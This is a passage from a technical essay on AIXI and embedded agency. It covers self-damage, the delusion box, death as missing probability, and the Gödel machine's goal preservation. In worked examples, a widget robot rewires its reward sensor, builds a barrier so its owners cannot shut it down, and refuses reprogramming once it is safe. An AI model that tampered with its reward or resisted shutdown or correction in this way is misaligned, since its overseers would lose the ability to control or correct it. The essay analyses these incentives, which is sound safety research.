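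A person who has never taken a dangerous drug can see how it harms others and expect it to harm her too. Bensinger argues that AIXI cannot draw this kind of inference, even from a physically identical machine, because its hypotheses describe only computable things and AIXI itself is not computable. One commenter on his post suggested that several copies of AIXItl might learn to avoid anvils after seeing one fall on a copy. Another replied that the destruction of a copy would be just another percept to the survivors.

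Everitt and colleagues reach a related result about ignorant agents, which do not foresee the effects of modifying themselves and so have no reason to avoid harmful modifications.

### A component with no apparent purpose

An argument from the online debate about AIXI suggests that the robot could become a greater danger to its own processor as it came to understand its wiring better.

To evaluate an action, AIXI inserts it into a model of the world, perhaps as a voltage on the wire that drives the robot's arm. In the real robot, the processor sets that voltage, but in the model the inserted action sets it, so the processor appears useless. It uses power, gives off heat and feeds an unpredictable signal into a wire whose voltage is already set. AIXI would therefore remove the processor, as an engineer would remove a noisy, useless load connected across an important output. A robot with a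 cruder model is safer because it treats its computer as a sealed box that must have power for anything to work.

One objection is that no program can predict its own output before computing it. Any computable agent therefore has to treat some part of itself as a black box, and a sensible agent would not tamper with a part it did not understand. But to follow that policy, the agent has to know which parts are its own and what counts as tampering. Removing a chip presumably counts, and moving the whole machine to another room might, depending on what the chip needs. Designers could list forbidden changes, but a clever agent would have options not on the list.

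The argument also depends on where the model inserts the action. If the model inserts it at the arm, the processor looks redundant. If it inserts the action in a memory cell inside the processor, scrapping the processor breaks the path from the action to the arm, and the model predicts no more widgets. As long as the processor works, both models fit the robot's history equally well. AIXI would favour the model with the shorter program, but nobody in this debate has worked out which program is shorter.

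### Whether a blank future is enough

AIXI may not need a concept of death to avoid dying. Its hypotheses include programs that output a reward of 0 forever after a certain event, and such a program affects AIXI's choices just as a belief that the event would kill it would.

Let $p$ be the probability that scrapping the part ends all reward. Scrapping it is then worth $1 + 5.4(1-p)$, and the robot refuses when this is less than 6, that is, when

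$$p > \frac{0.4}{5.4} \approx 0.074$$

An 8% suspicion that the part is vital is enough for the robot to leave it alone. With a discount factor of 0.9999, working forever is worth 6,000, and a suspicion of 1 in 15,000 is enough. Patience made the robot more likely to rewire its sensor, but here it makes the robot more careful because it has more to lose.

Whether the suspicion gets that high depends on AIXI's prior. Suppose two programs fit the history, one in which scrapping the processor is harmless and a longer one in which it is fatal. The impatient robot keeps its processor only if the fatal program is at most three bits longer, while the patient robot keeps it if the difference is at most 13 bits.

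Bensinger expects the program that predicts the agent's death to be too long for the agent to favor. Xia suggests representing death with a special symbol or with programs that halt. Bensinger answers that a program with an extra rule for an event that has never happened will always be longer than some program that fits the same history without the rule. Xia points out that a universal predictor that has seen 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 may well expect 2 and then zeros forever. Bensinger replies that an agent's history doesn't decline so regularly. He argues that it mixes good and bad moments, and every run of zeros in it has eventually ended, so the simplest prediction is that this pattern will continue.

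Commenters on Bensinger's post disputed this. One argued that a program that simulates physics needs no special rule for death, because the robot stops when its processor breaks in the simulation. The program would instead need an exception for the robot to carry on. Another commenter replied that every program already has to single out the robot's hardware, since it must specify which signals in its simulated universe are the robot's percepts. Both points seem right, and together they leave open which program is shorter. Bensinger shows only that some program without death is shorter than the same program with death added as an extra rule, not that it is shorter than a physical model from which the robot's breakdown follows.

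Cole Wyeth, commenting on the same post years later, added that AIXI does consider histories that end, because some programs run forever without printing any more output. Such programs leave some probability unassigned, which Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying.

The commenter who raised the point about percepts also gave an example in which AIXI would probably learn that damage to its hardware is harmful. The agent runs on machines in several cities, which share their data. Whenever a machine breaks, the agent can no longer see or act in that city. After a few such losses, the shortest program that fits the history will presumably connect broken machines with lost control in general, and the agent can apply this to the machines that remain. This avoids the difficulty in the anvil case because the agent survives the loss of some hardware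 and can learn from it, which a robot with only one processor cannot do.

### The Simpleton Gambit

An agent can also disable itself on purpose. In Orseau and Ring's Simpleton Gambit, it gives up choosing its actions in return for a very high reward. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, a utility maximiser accepts because no other action would bring as much reward. The environment can read the agent's code, so it can check whether the agent has become a simpleton. It cannot write to the code, unlike the environment in Ring and Orseau's later model.

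Suppose the widget robot is offered a reward of 1 at every step, starting with the next one. If the offer is genuine, it is worth 9, the same as rewiring the sensor, so the robot accepts. It has done well by its own standard, but it no longer makes widgets for the people who wanted them, and it cannot reverse its decision.

Accepting a false offer is much worse than attempting a rewiring that fails. If the rewiring fails, the robot loses only one step, and the attempt is worth the risk at any probability of success above 1/6. A robot that accepts a false offer gives up the ability to work and gets nothing. If $p$ is now the probability that the offer is genuine, accepting is worth $9p$, which exceeds 6 only when $p$ is greater than 2/3.

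Unlike an agent that already knows its environment, a learning agent has to guess which offers are genuine, and it cannot learn from a wrong guess. AIXI's assumption about its own future makes this worse. Suppose the robot thinks the offer has an even chance of being genuine. If it assumes that it could return to work after a disappointment, it values acceptance at 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5.4 = 7.2 and accepts. The true value is 4.5, less than it would have earned by ignoring the offer. When the probability that the offer is genuine is between 1/6 and 2/3, the robot accepts only because it wrongly assumes that it could return to work.

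### A trade that AIXItl cannot make

The same oversight can make an agent miss a good opportunity without breaking anything. One example is a game set in Botworld, a simulated grid world where each robot runs on a small computer whose program occupies numbered memory registers.

The game lasts five steps and has two cells. A robot called Rob starts in the left cell, its home, with cargo worth \$1. A robot called Omega waits in the right cell with cargo worth \$100. Rob's score is the value of the cargo in the home cell at the end. Omega is willing to swap, but it lacks the computing power to simulate Rob and check that Rob will keep the bargain, so it reads the first eight registers of Rob's computer instead. Omega will swap only if they contain a plain instruction to drop the cargo at the next step, followed by a loop that does nothing for the rest of that step.

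Rob wins by moving right, rewriting its registers in time for the inspection, dropping its cargo as Omega drops the \$100, picking up the \$100 and going home. A short program written for this task does so every time.

AIXItl never makes the trade, however large it is and however often it plays. The trade requires Rob to replace AIXItl's program for a while, and none of AIXItl's actions can replace it. Those actions go to Rob's output register, while the program occupies other registers and stays the same from step to step.

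If AIXItl's output were connected to the program registers, it would remain AIXItl only until its first action. It would probably disable itself before learning anything, because it starts with no idea what its actions do and nearly everything it could write into its own program would be useless as a program. A more careful arrangement saves a backup of AIXItl, runs whatever program it has written until that program finishes, and then restores the backup. Rob could perhaps learn to write useful programs this way. However, AIXItl would not know what the backup was for and would have no particular reason to protect it.

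Omega's demand to inspect Rob's code is artificial, but heat can also reveal how much Rob is computing. In another game, Rob and Omega get 2 each if both cooperate. Rob can get 3 and leave Omega with nothing if it finds a way to exploit Omega, but finding one takes a lot of computation. Omega measures Rob's temperature and defects if Rob heats up, in which case both get 1. If Rob runs AIXItl, it searches through an enormous number of programs in every cycle and cannot choose to compute less, so it heats up and gets 1.

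People could not rewrite their brains for Omega's inspection either, so losing these games does not prove a lack of intelligence. The games do show that Hutter's guarantee for AIXItl depends on the private tapes. Once AIXItl runs inside the world it acts on, a far smaller program can beat it.

### An agent that doubts its own influence

An agent built like AIXI might also conclude that none of its actions has any effect, an outcome known as existential despair. Suppose the robot works out the physics of its workshop, including the physics of its own computer. One program that fits its history simulates the workshop and inserts the robot's chosen action at the arm. Another program simulates everything, including the computer, and calculates the arm's movement from physics alone, without reading the robot's chosen action. This second program may well be shorter, because it needs no instructions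 for finding the right wire and overriding physics there.

The purely physical program predicts the same reward for every action, so it cannot influence the robot's choice, however much weight it has. The choice depends on the remaining programs, some of which may be strange. Suppose the program that inserts the action at the arm is 20 bits longer than the purely physical one. Another program is only 15 bits longer than the physical one, and it predicts that a peculiar sequence of movements, which the robot has never tried, will bring the maximum reward forever. This strange program has 32 times the weight of the one that inserts the action at the arm, so the robot tries the movements. When they fail, the robot's observations rule that program out, but infinitely many others like it remain.

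However, the purely physical program must predict the robot's choices to remain a viable hypothesis, because the robot's percepts show what the arm did. No program among AIXI's hypotheses can compute AIXI's choices exactly. The program that inserts the action doesn't need to, because it reads them from the tape. Suppose a probabilistic version of the physical program assigns a probability of 0.9 to each choice the robot makes. Its weight relative to the other program then falls by a tenth at every step, so it loses its 20-bit advantage after about 130 steps.

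This reply works best for an agent whose behaviour is hard to predict. If the robot only makes widgets, a short program can predict that it will keep making them. The hypothesis that its choices have no effect then survives until the robot does something unexpected.

### Learning from pain and near misses

According to a comment by Wyeth on Bensinger's post, Hutter does not expect the anvil problem to matter in practice. An agent with a camera sees its own hand move when it writes and reads what it has written, so it forms a model of its own hardware, except perhaps the part that produces and stores its actions. Another commenter imagined AIXI finding a computer whose outputs always match its own. AIXI could test the connection by making a trivial change to the computer. If it found that its influence on the world depended on this computer, it would have good reason not to damage it. Bensinger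 thought that AIXI would still treat the computer as a useful tool and would experiment on it more freely than a person would on her own brain. The commenter replied that the prospect of losing all influence would give AIXI enough reason to be careful.

Training could help the agent avoid damaging itself. Engineers could punish it a little whenever it approached something dangerous, much as pain warns an animal. They could also make small, reversible changes to its hardware, such as holding a magnet near a fuse so that its right arm slows down. A universal predictor generalises very well, so Xia expects it to recognise a ninth danger after eight examples.

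Bensinger answers that the agent would learn what its trainers punish, which may differ from what would destroy it. It would have no reason to fear a danger the trainers had not noticed. It might also accept a brief punishment to find out whether there was a large reward at the bottom of a cliff. Preventing that might require a punishment about as large as all the reward the agent could still earn, and an agent so frightened would be of little use for rescuing climbers.

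The robot's figures illustrate another of his objections, that the agent will notice where the punishments come from. Scrapping the processor seems to gain the robot 0.4, so a penalty of 1 for reaching towards it deters the robot as long as it thinks the penalty is more than 40% likely. One day, while the trainer is out of the room, the robot reaches for the processor, which does no harm in itself, and no penalty arrives. The robot now has good evidence that the penalty came from the trainer, and it scraps the processor.

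That objection is weaker against near misses that involve real damage. When a magnet slows the robot's arm, the robot makes fewer widgets whether or not anyone is watching. Bensinger points out that some damage would erase the memory of the lesson, but this rules out only some lessons. The robot would still have to extrapolate from a slow arm to a dead processor, which again raises the question of which program is shorter.

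Human experience doesn't settle whether an agent with a false theory of itself will come to harm. Many people have believed in an immortal soul and still avoided cliffs, which suggests that such an agent can stay safe. But humans may avoid danger largely because they evolved to feel pain. People born unable to feel it often injure themselves badly, sometimes fatally, although they reason about their bodies as well as anyone else.

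### Mistakes that no learner can undo

Some of Bensinger's critics think he blames AIXI for a difficulty that every learner has. If an agent must press one of two buttons, and doesn't know which one destroys it and which does nothing, it will destroy itself in half of the possible cases, whether or not it can represent its own death. Proofs that a learning agent will eventually do well therefore often assume that the environment is ergodic, which roughly means that the agent can recover from any mistake. A world with anvils that can destroy the agent is not ergodic. One commenter, a parent, said that his own children would have been maimed or killed long ago without constant supervision.

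Bensinger accepts that ignorance is dangerous for everyone but distinguishes it from bias, because more experience cures ignorance. If AIXI's prior is biased against every hypothesis on which its hardware matters, it may still destroy that hardware after seeing a thousand other machines crushed, whereas a child would need to see very few to learn the danger. On this account, a robot that scraps its processor is evidence for Bensinger's claim about AIXI only if it does so after years of studying processors, because any ignorant agent could make that mistake in its first minute.

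Both sides expect an untrained agent to be a danger to itself, and starting knowledge or supervision could help it through that period. They disagree about an experienced agent, and resolving that disagreement depends on the comparison of program lengths, which neither side has made.

One commenter doubted that self-destruction was worth preventing, arguing that an AI foolish enough to destroy itself only wastes money. Bensinger replied that it also wastes time and intellectual effort. He thinks that agents with AIXI's blind spot are unlikely to become either very dangerous or very useful, because they would be poor at improving themselves. This is reassuring only if nobody corrects the blind spot, and people who want a useful machine have good reason to correct it.

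### An AIXI that recomputes its past choices

One such correction changes how AIXI interprets its own history. AIXI's formula determines what it does after histories it could have produced itself, but not what it should do if something has interfered with its actions, such as an electrode in its processor that made it choose badly.

The usual extension takes the record of past actions as given and continues from there. AIXI is then like someone who takes over the controller after watching a careless friend play a video game. That person can learn from the bad moves how the game responds to them but not why the friend made them, and AIXI likewise learns nothing about electrodes.

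The modified version ignores the record of actions. It uses its percepts to work out which action it would have chosen at each past step, and treats those as the actions it took. Suppose the robot chooses to reach left, but a magnet near the processor makes the arm go right, and the camera captures this. The usual version has nothing to explain, because its recorded action is "right" and the arm went right. The modified version takes its action to have been "left", so it needs a hypothesis that explains why the arm went right when a magnet was nearby. The physics of magnets and processors is a good candidate.

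A theorem supports this version. Let $\mu$ be the environment and $f$ a computable rule by which some interference changes the agent's chosen actions. Let $\mu_f$ be the environment that results from counting the interference as part of the world. Then

$$V(\text{modified AIXI with interference } f,\ \text{in } \mu) = V(\text{ordinary AIXI},\ \text{in } \mu_f)$$

where $V$ is the expected discounted reward. The equality holds because both agents choose the same action after the same percepts, and the interference then changes it in the same way. Since $\mu_f$ is an environment of the kind AIXI was designed for, the modified agent handles interference as well as AIXI handles anything else.

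The application to anvils goes beyond the theorem and relies on an informal argument about generalisation. If engineers disturb the agent's processor in small ways before they give it any powerful tools, it should learn how physical events interfere with its choices. It can then infer that crushing the processor would interfere with them permanently, and perhaps end its reward forever. This seems plausible, and it explains why the modified agent might learn more from such disturbances than ordinary AIXI would. But it depends on engineers arranging the disturbances.

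It also assumes that the agent computes its choices perfectly. A physical approximation would choose better with more computing power. After an upgrade, it might find that its earlier choices differed from the ones it now recomputes. It could mistake its past errors for interference and conclude that acquiring more computing power prevents interference. Nobody has proved whether this would happen.

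### Predicting actions and percepts together

A more direct fix would let the agent's hypotheses predict its own actions as well as its percepts. Such a hypothesis could in principle describe a future in which the robot's processor is gone and its actions stop. Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter tested in an environment that returns each action as the next percept, is based on this idea.

Ordinary AIXI handles that environment easily. If the program that copies actions is 10 bits long, AIXI's weight for the correct percepts never falls below $2^{-10}$, however long the interaction lasts and whatever the agent does. Joint AIXI's weight has no such lower limit when an adversary chooses the actions, though no program could generate the sequences the adversary would need. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that the joint prior does not "dominate" AIXI's, which means that it does not always give the correct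 percepts at least some fixed fraction of the weight that AIXI's prior gives them. They conjecture that AIXI's prior does not dominate the joint one either.

The two priors diverge because joint AIXI also judges hypotheses by how well they predict its own actions. A hypothesis can gain weight by predicting those actions, even if it predicts the environment's responses poorly. Joint AIXI therefore treats its own choices as evidence about its environment, which ordinary AIXI never does because it takes its actions as given.

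Rescaling the probabilities fixes the problem with joint AIXI in deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it would work in stochastic ones, but the question is open. The copying environment also contains no hardware for the agent to break, so the theorems do not show whether joint AIXI would protect its processor.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* goes further in the same direction. Its agents hold beliefs about whole universes that contain them, and they use the oracles of reflective AIXI to ensure that their hypotheses include the true universe. When they do, the agents' predictions converge on the truth. Such an agent can treat what happens to a similar agent as evidence about itself, which Bensinger says AIXI cannot do. The paper uses this inference mainly to explain how similar agents might come to cooperate, but it could also apply to a robot that sees its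 twin lose a processor. The convergence guarantee would not be enough to save the robot, because it covers predictions about events that actually occur, and a robot that has never scrapped its processor may still be wrong about what would happen if it did.

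## The case that the agent protects its own hardware

Suppose the widget robot has learned that its rewards stop when its processor stops, so it won't scrap the processor by mistake. It plans to rewire its sensor, which is worth 9 as long as nobody interferes. But its owners want widgets, and before each step after the rewiring there is a 10% chance that they shut the robot down for good. A reward one step away then counts for 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, a reward two steps away for 0.81², and so on:

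0 + 0.81 + 0.81² + 0.81³ + … = 0.81 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.3.

Removing the risk is therefore worth about 4.7 to the robot, although nobody gave it a goal about its processor or its off switch. With a discount factor of 0.99, removing the same risk would be worth about 91. Steve Omohundro predicted this self-preservation drive for goal-directed AI systems in general.

Honest work is worth 6, so if the owners shut down only robots that tamper, the threat of shutdown keeps the robot honest until it finds a way to prevent the shutdown. Suppose the robot could rewire the sensor and then build a barrier that keeps the owners out. If the barrier takes four steps to build, the plan is worth about 6.3 and the robot goes ahead, but a fifth step lowers the value to 5.9 and the robot keeps making widgets.

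Rewiring also lets the robot protect itself without losing reward. A robot that has not been rewired gives up 0.6 of a widget for every step it spends on a barrier. Once rewired, it receives its reward of 1 whatever its arms are doing, so it can spend all its time on its own safety.

### An agent whose only aim is to survive

The second half of Ring and Orseau's paper turns this into an argument about universal agents, using the model in which the environment can rewrite the agent's program. For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, whose utility function is

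$$u_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c_t = c_0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$c_0$ is the agent's original program and $c_t$ is the program that comes back at step $t$. The survival agent gives equal weight to every step up to a fixed horizon and none to later steps, so it maximises the expected number of steps within the horizon on which its program is still $c_0$.

A survival agent has some reason to explore, because understanding its environment helps it avoid dangers. Ring and Orseau argue that it will still stop exploring in some environments. In their example, one action leaves the agent's program alone, and the other deletes the program for one step, after which the environment restores it. Once the agent considers it likely enough that its environment works this way, it never tries the second action again.

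The environment may change after that. If the second action became harmless, or began to open a shelter, the agent would never find out. Its caution can therefore keep it from learning something it needs to know to survive.

The survival agent has little reason to use the delusion box, because seeing the world accurately might help protect its code and a false picture doesn't. Ring and Orseau do allow for unusual environments that modify any agent that doesn't use the box. In those environments, the best survival agent would use it.

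### When a reward maximiser behaves like a survival agent

A reward maximiser with a delusion box can behave exactly like the survival agent. Ring and Orseau argue for this in a special case, which has three conditions:

1. The agent's program can only be the original or a simpleton like the one in the Simpleton Gambit, which here also sets the box to output 0.
2. The agent can alter its reward without losing any information. The rest of its observation has room for everything the inner environment sends, including the true reward.
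3. The agent already knows its environment.

While the original program is running, it sets the box to output a reward of 1 at every step, because an agent that received less would not be optimal. If the environment replaces the program with the simpleton, the reward is 0. The agent therefore receives a reward of 1 exactly when its program is the original one, which is the survival agent's utility function. Both agents also have the same horizon, so they assign the same value to each course of action and make the same choices.

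The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on the first condition, which makes every change to the program disastrous for the reward. Ring and Orseau nevertheless think the case applies more generally, and that real reward maximisers with a delusion box can behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". They also expect a learning agent to end up behaving like the agent that knows its environment, which seems plausible, but they don't prove it.

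The argument depends on the delusion box. Without it, the widget robot would need an intact program to earn any reward, but would earn one on only 60% of steps, so it would have to divide its time between staying safe and making widgets. The box keeps the reward at 1, so the robot only has to stay safe.

### Agents that have to watch the world

The second condition lets the reward maximiser keep watching for threats while it falsifies its reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents can't do this, because using the box blinds them.

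Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first seek safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box for long enough to satisfy its goal. It might instead pursue the goal without the box, unless that looked too dangerous. They don't determine which it would do, because that depends heavily on the goal.

For the prediction-seeking agent, Ring and Orseau consider another simpleton, which sets the box to pass on the true observations. Those are hard to predict, so an agent that turns into this simpleton would make a long run of errors, which gives it good reason to protect its code. But to watch for danger, the agent must let in observations that it may fail to predict. Ring and Orseau think it may still find the box appealing.

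The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, but it does not become a survival agent. Ring and Orseau show this with a simpler, related agent that scores a point whenever an observation surprises it. They assume that a modified agent receives only predictable inputs, so the agent has to stay intact to be surprised. But even an intact agent scores nothing in a predictable environment, so it must keep looking for surprises and may have to accept some danger to find them. Like the honest widget robot, it needs its program to pursue another goal.

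### Death as missing probability

The agent could lose its code only after Ring and Orseau placed that code inside the environment. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) found that AIXI, as Hutter defined it, may be concerned with death.

The concern comes from the programs that stop printing percepts and so leave some probability unassigned. Nobody can remove them all from the prior, since no algorithm can identify every program that will fall silent. For an environment $\nu$, a history $h$ and an action $a$, the unassigned part, or shortfall, is

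$$L_\nu(h, a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h, a)$$

where the sum runs over all possible percepts $e$. If the rewired robot gives a probability of 0.9 to another widget report and 0 to every other percept, the shortfall is 0.1.

Martin and colleagues interpret this shortfall as the probability that the agent dies at that step. If no percept arrives, the agent's policy has no input, so the agent never acts again.

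A more familiar way to model death is as a state that the agent can't leave, in which it receives the same "death percept" forever. Martin and colleagues prove that the two models are equivalent for an agent that maximises expected reward, if the death percept carries a reward of 0. They assign the environment's missing probability to the death percept. This adds terms to the expected reward, but each is multiplied by 0, so every policy keeps its value.

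AIXI therefore behaves as if death were worth 0, although this number appears nowhere in its definition. If the shortfall is 0.1 at every step after the rewiring, AIXI's formula values the rewired sensor at 4.3, the same as for a robot that expects its owners to shut it down.

### What happens when rewards are negative

Adding the same number to every reward normally doesn't change which plan an agent chooses, because the value of every plan changes by the same amount. Death is an exception in this model because its value stays at 0.

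Martin and colleagues prove two theorems about an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and at least one action has a nonzero value, the agent will not take an action that leads to certain and immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action as soon as it can.

The widget robot shows the effect if we subtract 1 from all its rewards, so that it gets 0 for a step with a widget report and −1 for a step without one.

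| Plan | Rewards of 0 and 1 | Rewards of −1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Work for ever | 6 | −4 |
| Rewire the sensor | 9 | −1 |
| Die at once, if death is worth 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Die at once, if death brings the lowest reward for ever | 0 | −10 |

The values in the first two rows fall by 10 and keep their order. In the third row, death goes from the worst plan to the best. Designers could avoid this by explicitly defining a death state and lowering its reward along with the others. Death then remains the worst plan, as the last row shows.

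The table also shows a limit to the second theorem. Once the robot has rewired its sensor, it receives 0 at every step and would gain nothing by dying. Martin and colleagues describe the suicidal agent as one with rewards between −1 and 0, but their proof holds only if every reward is below 0.

If we subtract 0.7 instead of 1, working is worth −1, rewiring is worth 2 and death is still worth 0. The robot would then destroy itself unless it could reach its sensor, in which case it would rewire the sensor and then have a reason to stay alive.

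Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a tripwire. The agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, instead of improving itself further. Other tripwires require designers to specify a forbidden condition, which a clever agent may find a way around, but this agent would not want to avoid its tripwire. They call the proposal tentative and accept that a suicidal agent would be dangerous. They also accept that giving it a safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem. Such an agent might also want to make sure that nobody could switch it on again.

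### Why the agent becomes more confident that it will survive

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to estimate its chance of dying without ever observing its own death, so the only direct evidence it can collect is that it has survived each step so far.

Suppose the rewired robot starts with two equally probable hypotheses. Under the risky one, it has a 10% chance of shutdown before each step. The safe one makes the same predictions except that shutdown never happens. Each step the robot survives multiplies the odds of the risky hypothesis by 0.9, so after 22 steps the safe one is about ten times as likely. The robot's estimate of its chance of shutdown before the next step falls from 5% to 0.9%, and the value it places on protection falls from about 2.4 to about 0.4.

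If the risky hypothesis is true, only about one such robot in ten gets this far, and those that do are wrong about the danger, which is still 10%. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that the odds of a risky environment against its safe counterpart never rise, whatever the agent experiences. They also prove that AIXI's estimated chance of death approaches zero over an endless history, even if the true environment is risky. An agent under a constant 10% risk will almost certainly not survive that long, so for it the result mainly shows which way its beliefs will move.

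A better starting hypothesis delays the effect. If the robot has seen its owners shut down many other robots, the safe program may need ten extra bits to make an exception for this one. The risky program then starts with about 1,000 times the weight of the safe one, and the robot has to survive 66 steps before the two have equal weight.

The theorems cover only the actions that the agent takes. In an example from the paper, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so the hypotheses that jumping is fatal and that it is harmless predict the same history, and their relative odds don't change. AIXI can therefore become sure that it will live forever without ruling out that a jump would kill it. An agent can remain afraid of risks it has avoided, even as it becomes overconfident about those it has survived.

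### Whether the missing probability means death

Hutter later questioned the interpretation he had helped propose. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write that they know of no strong arguments that the missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. A program can stop producing output when nothing threatens the agent. The agent might also expect percepts to continue after its hardware is gone, as the anvil problem illustrates.

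They propose that the missing probability may instead represent ignorance. Some programs have stopped making predictions, and the agent doesn't know how to distribute the probability they leave behind. One cautious approach is to value each policy as if this probability went to the worst possible continuation. The mathematical tool for this is the Choquet integral, from the theory of imprecise probabilities.

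The choice of interpretation makes no difference for the ordinary widget robot. Its lowest reward is 0, so the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two values are equal whenever the lowest possible reward is 0.

In other cases, the interpretation decides whether the agent protects itself. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. The first brings a reward of 1. The second brings a reward of 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The discount halves with every step, starting at 1/2. If the end of the interaction is death, then

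$$V(\text{always safe}) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots = 1$$

$$V(\text{always risky}) = 2\left(\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \tfrac1{64} + \dots\right) = \tfrac23$$

and the agent plays safe. If the end means ignorance, the worst continuation is a reward of 1 at every step, because the environment has no lower reward. The risky policy is then worth 4/3, and the agent prefers it.

With the robot's negative rewards, the change has the opposite effect. The worst continuation is a reward of −1 forever, so dying at once is worth −10 and the robot no longer has an incentive to destroy itself. The tripwire would therefore fail if designers made the agent treat missing probability this pessimistically.

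Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and do not claim that pessimism is the right response to ignorance. An agent could instead ignore the silent programs and scale up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1. Missing probability would then give it no reason to care about survival. It could still have a reason if programs that continue to print percepts predict a reward of 0 after a shutdown. The robot's original reason for building a barrier needs only a prediction of that kind, so it doesn't depend on how the agent treats missing probability.

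### Whether the hardware is more than a means

A reward maximiser would give up its code or hardware if doing so brought more reward, so it does not value them for their own sake. When the end of the interaction counts as death in the perilous environment, the agent chooses the risky action every time once that action's reward is raised above 3, even though it then has only an even chance of surviving each step.

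Suppose someone offers the rewired robot a different program that leaves the sensor as it is but hides better from the owners, cutting the chance of shutdown from 10% to 5% per step. If the switch takes no time, it raises the robot's expected reward from 4.3 to 5.9. The robot accepts and loses its original program. A survival agent would refuse, because switching would reduce its utility to 0 from then on. The two agents behave the same way in Ring and Orseau's special case only because the only possible replacement there is a simpleton that gets no reward.

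Even the survival agent does not value hardware as such. Its utility function compares one text with another, and nothing in the model can damage the computer that runs the text. On a real machine, the agent would presumably guard the computer too, but only until it could move its program to a safer one. A reward maximiser might also let its owners scrap its processor if a copy elsewhere kept collecting the reward and its value function counted the copy's reward as part of its own future. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes the protected computer, so damage to the hardware can affect the agent directly.

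Whether the robot protects its hardware as a means or as an end matters to owners who want it to make widgets again. Suppose they offer to replace its program with one that restores the sensor and makes widgets, and promise not to shut it down afterwards. If restoring the sensor takes one step, the offer is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 to a reward maximiser. While the robot faces a 10% risk at every step, its present situation is worth only 4.3, so it accepts. Once it has a barrier that removes the risk, its situation is worth 9, so it refuses.

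## The case that the agent keeps its original goal

The robot judges every plan by the same utility function, which equals the latest reward, whether the plan is to rewire its sensor, scrap a part or build a barrier. Suppose it can also rewrite that function, as the chess agent could. During an ordinary step of work, it can then submit a command that sets its utility to 1 at every step, regardless of the sensor reading.

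The argument that an agent will keep its goal depends on the order of events. The robot has to decide before the change, so it judges the change by its present function. The new function would give every future the top score, including one in which the robot stands idle forever, but it is not yet in force. The change looks bad by the present function because an idle robot gets no reports. A successor with a different goal will usually do worse by the present function than a successor with the same goal.

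In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) extended this to advanced AI in general, predicting that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. He called this tendency a drive, meaning that it will be present unless designers counteract it. He also expected such systems to protect the mechanism that measures their utility from corruption. That conflicts with Ring and Orseau's argument about the delusion box, at least for an agent whose utility is the measurement itself.

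### A machine that changes only on proof

Schmidhuber, in *Gödel Machines*, built the same order of events into a design. His machine starts with a program in two parts. One part deals with the environment and can be any existing method, even AIXItl. The other part searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the program itself, what the designers know about the environment, and the utility function, which is typically the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher looks for a piece of new code together with a proof that

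$$u(\text{run the new code now}) > u(\text{leave the program as it is})$$

When it finds such a pair, the machine runs the code, which may rewrite any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

Leaving the program as it is means continuing the search, so the utility of doing so already includes every better rewrite that the search might find later. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem follows almost immediately. If the axioms are consistent, the machine never accepts a rewrite when it would do better to wait for another. The same reasoning applies to changes in how the machine rewrites itself, because a rewrite that allowed bad rewrites later would have low utility now.

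Both sides of the inequality use the utility function that the machine has before the rewrite. Schmidhuber considered whether the machine might switch to a "bogus" utility function under which it would expect big rewards, and answered that it would first have to prove the switch useful by its present function. His longer paper, *Goedel Machines*, allows changes to the utility function on that condition. In one of the paper's examples, reward comes from repeating one action as fast as possible, and the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, while keeping its goal.

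Before adopting a constant utility function, a widget robot built this way would have to prove that the change leads to more sensor reports. If the robot would idle after the change, that claim is false and can't be proved from true axioms. But Schmidhuber's theorem requires only that the axioms be consistent. Consistent axioms that misdescribed the robot's wiring could still let it derive the false conclusion that it can do without its processor.

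The proof requirement makes the machine conservative. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine may have to pass over good rewrites however much computing power it has. Schmidhuber also considers a looser rule, under which the machine accepts a rewrite if it can prove that the rewrite is no worse. Under this rule, the robot could adopt the constant utility function if it could prove that it would keep working exactly as before.

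### Three ways to judge a change

Most agents act on expectations rather than proofs. Everitt and colleagues asked which of these agents would still keep their goals, using the model in which every action also specifies the agent's next policy or utility function. The answer depends on which utility function the agent's value function uses to score future steps, and which policy it assumes the agent will follow at those steps.

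Let $t$ be the present step and $h_k$ the history of percepts and actions in the world up to step $k$. At step $k$ the agent also names $u_{k+1}$, its utility function for the next step. The three kinds of agent value an action at step $t$ as follows:

$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)\right]$$

$$Q^{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\right]$$

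$$Q^{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{actual}}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\right]$$

"Same" means that the agent averages over futures in which its present policy picks every action. "Actual" means that it averages over futures in which the policy it has named for each step picks the action at that step.

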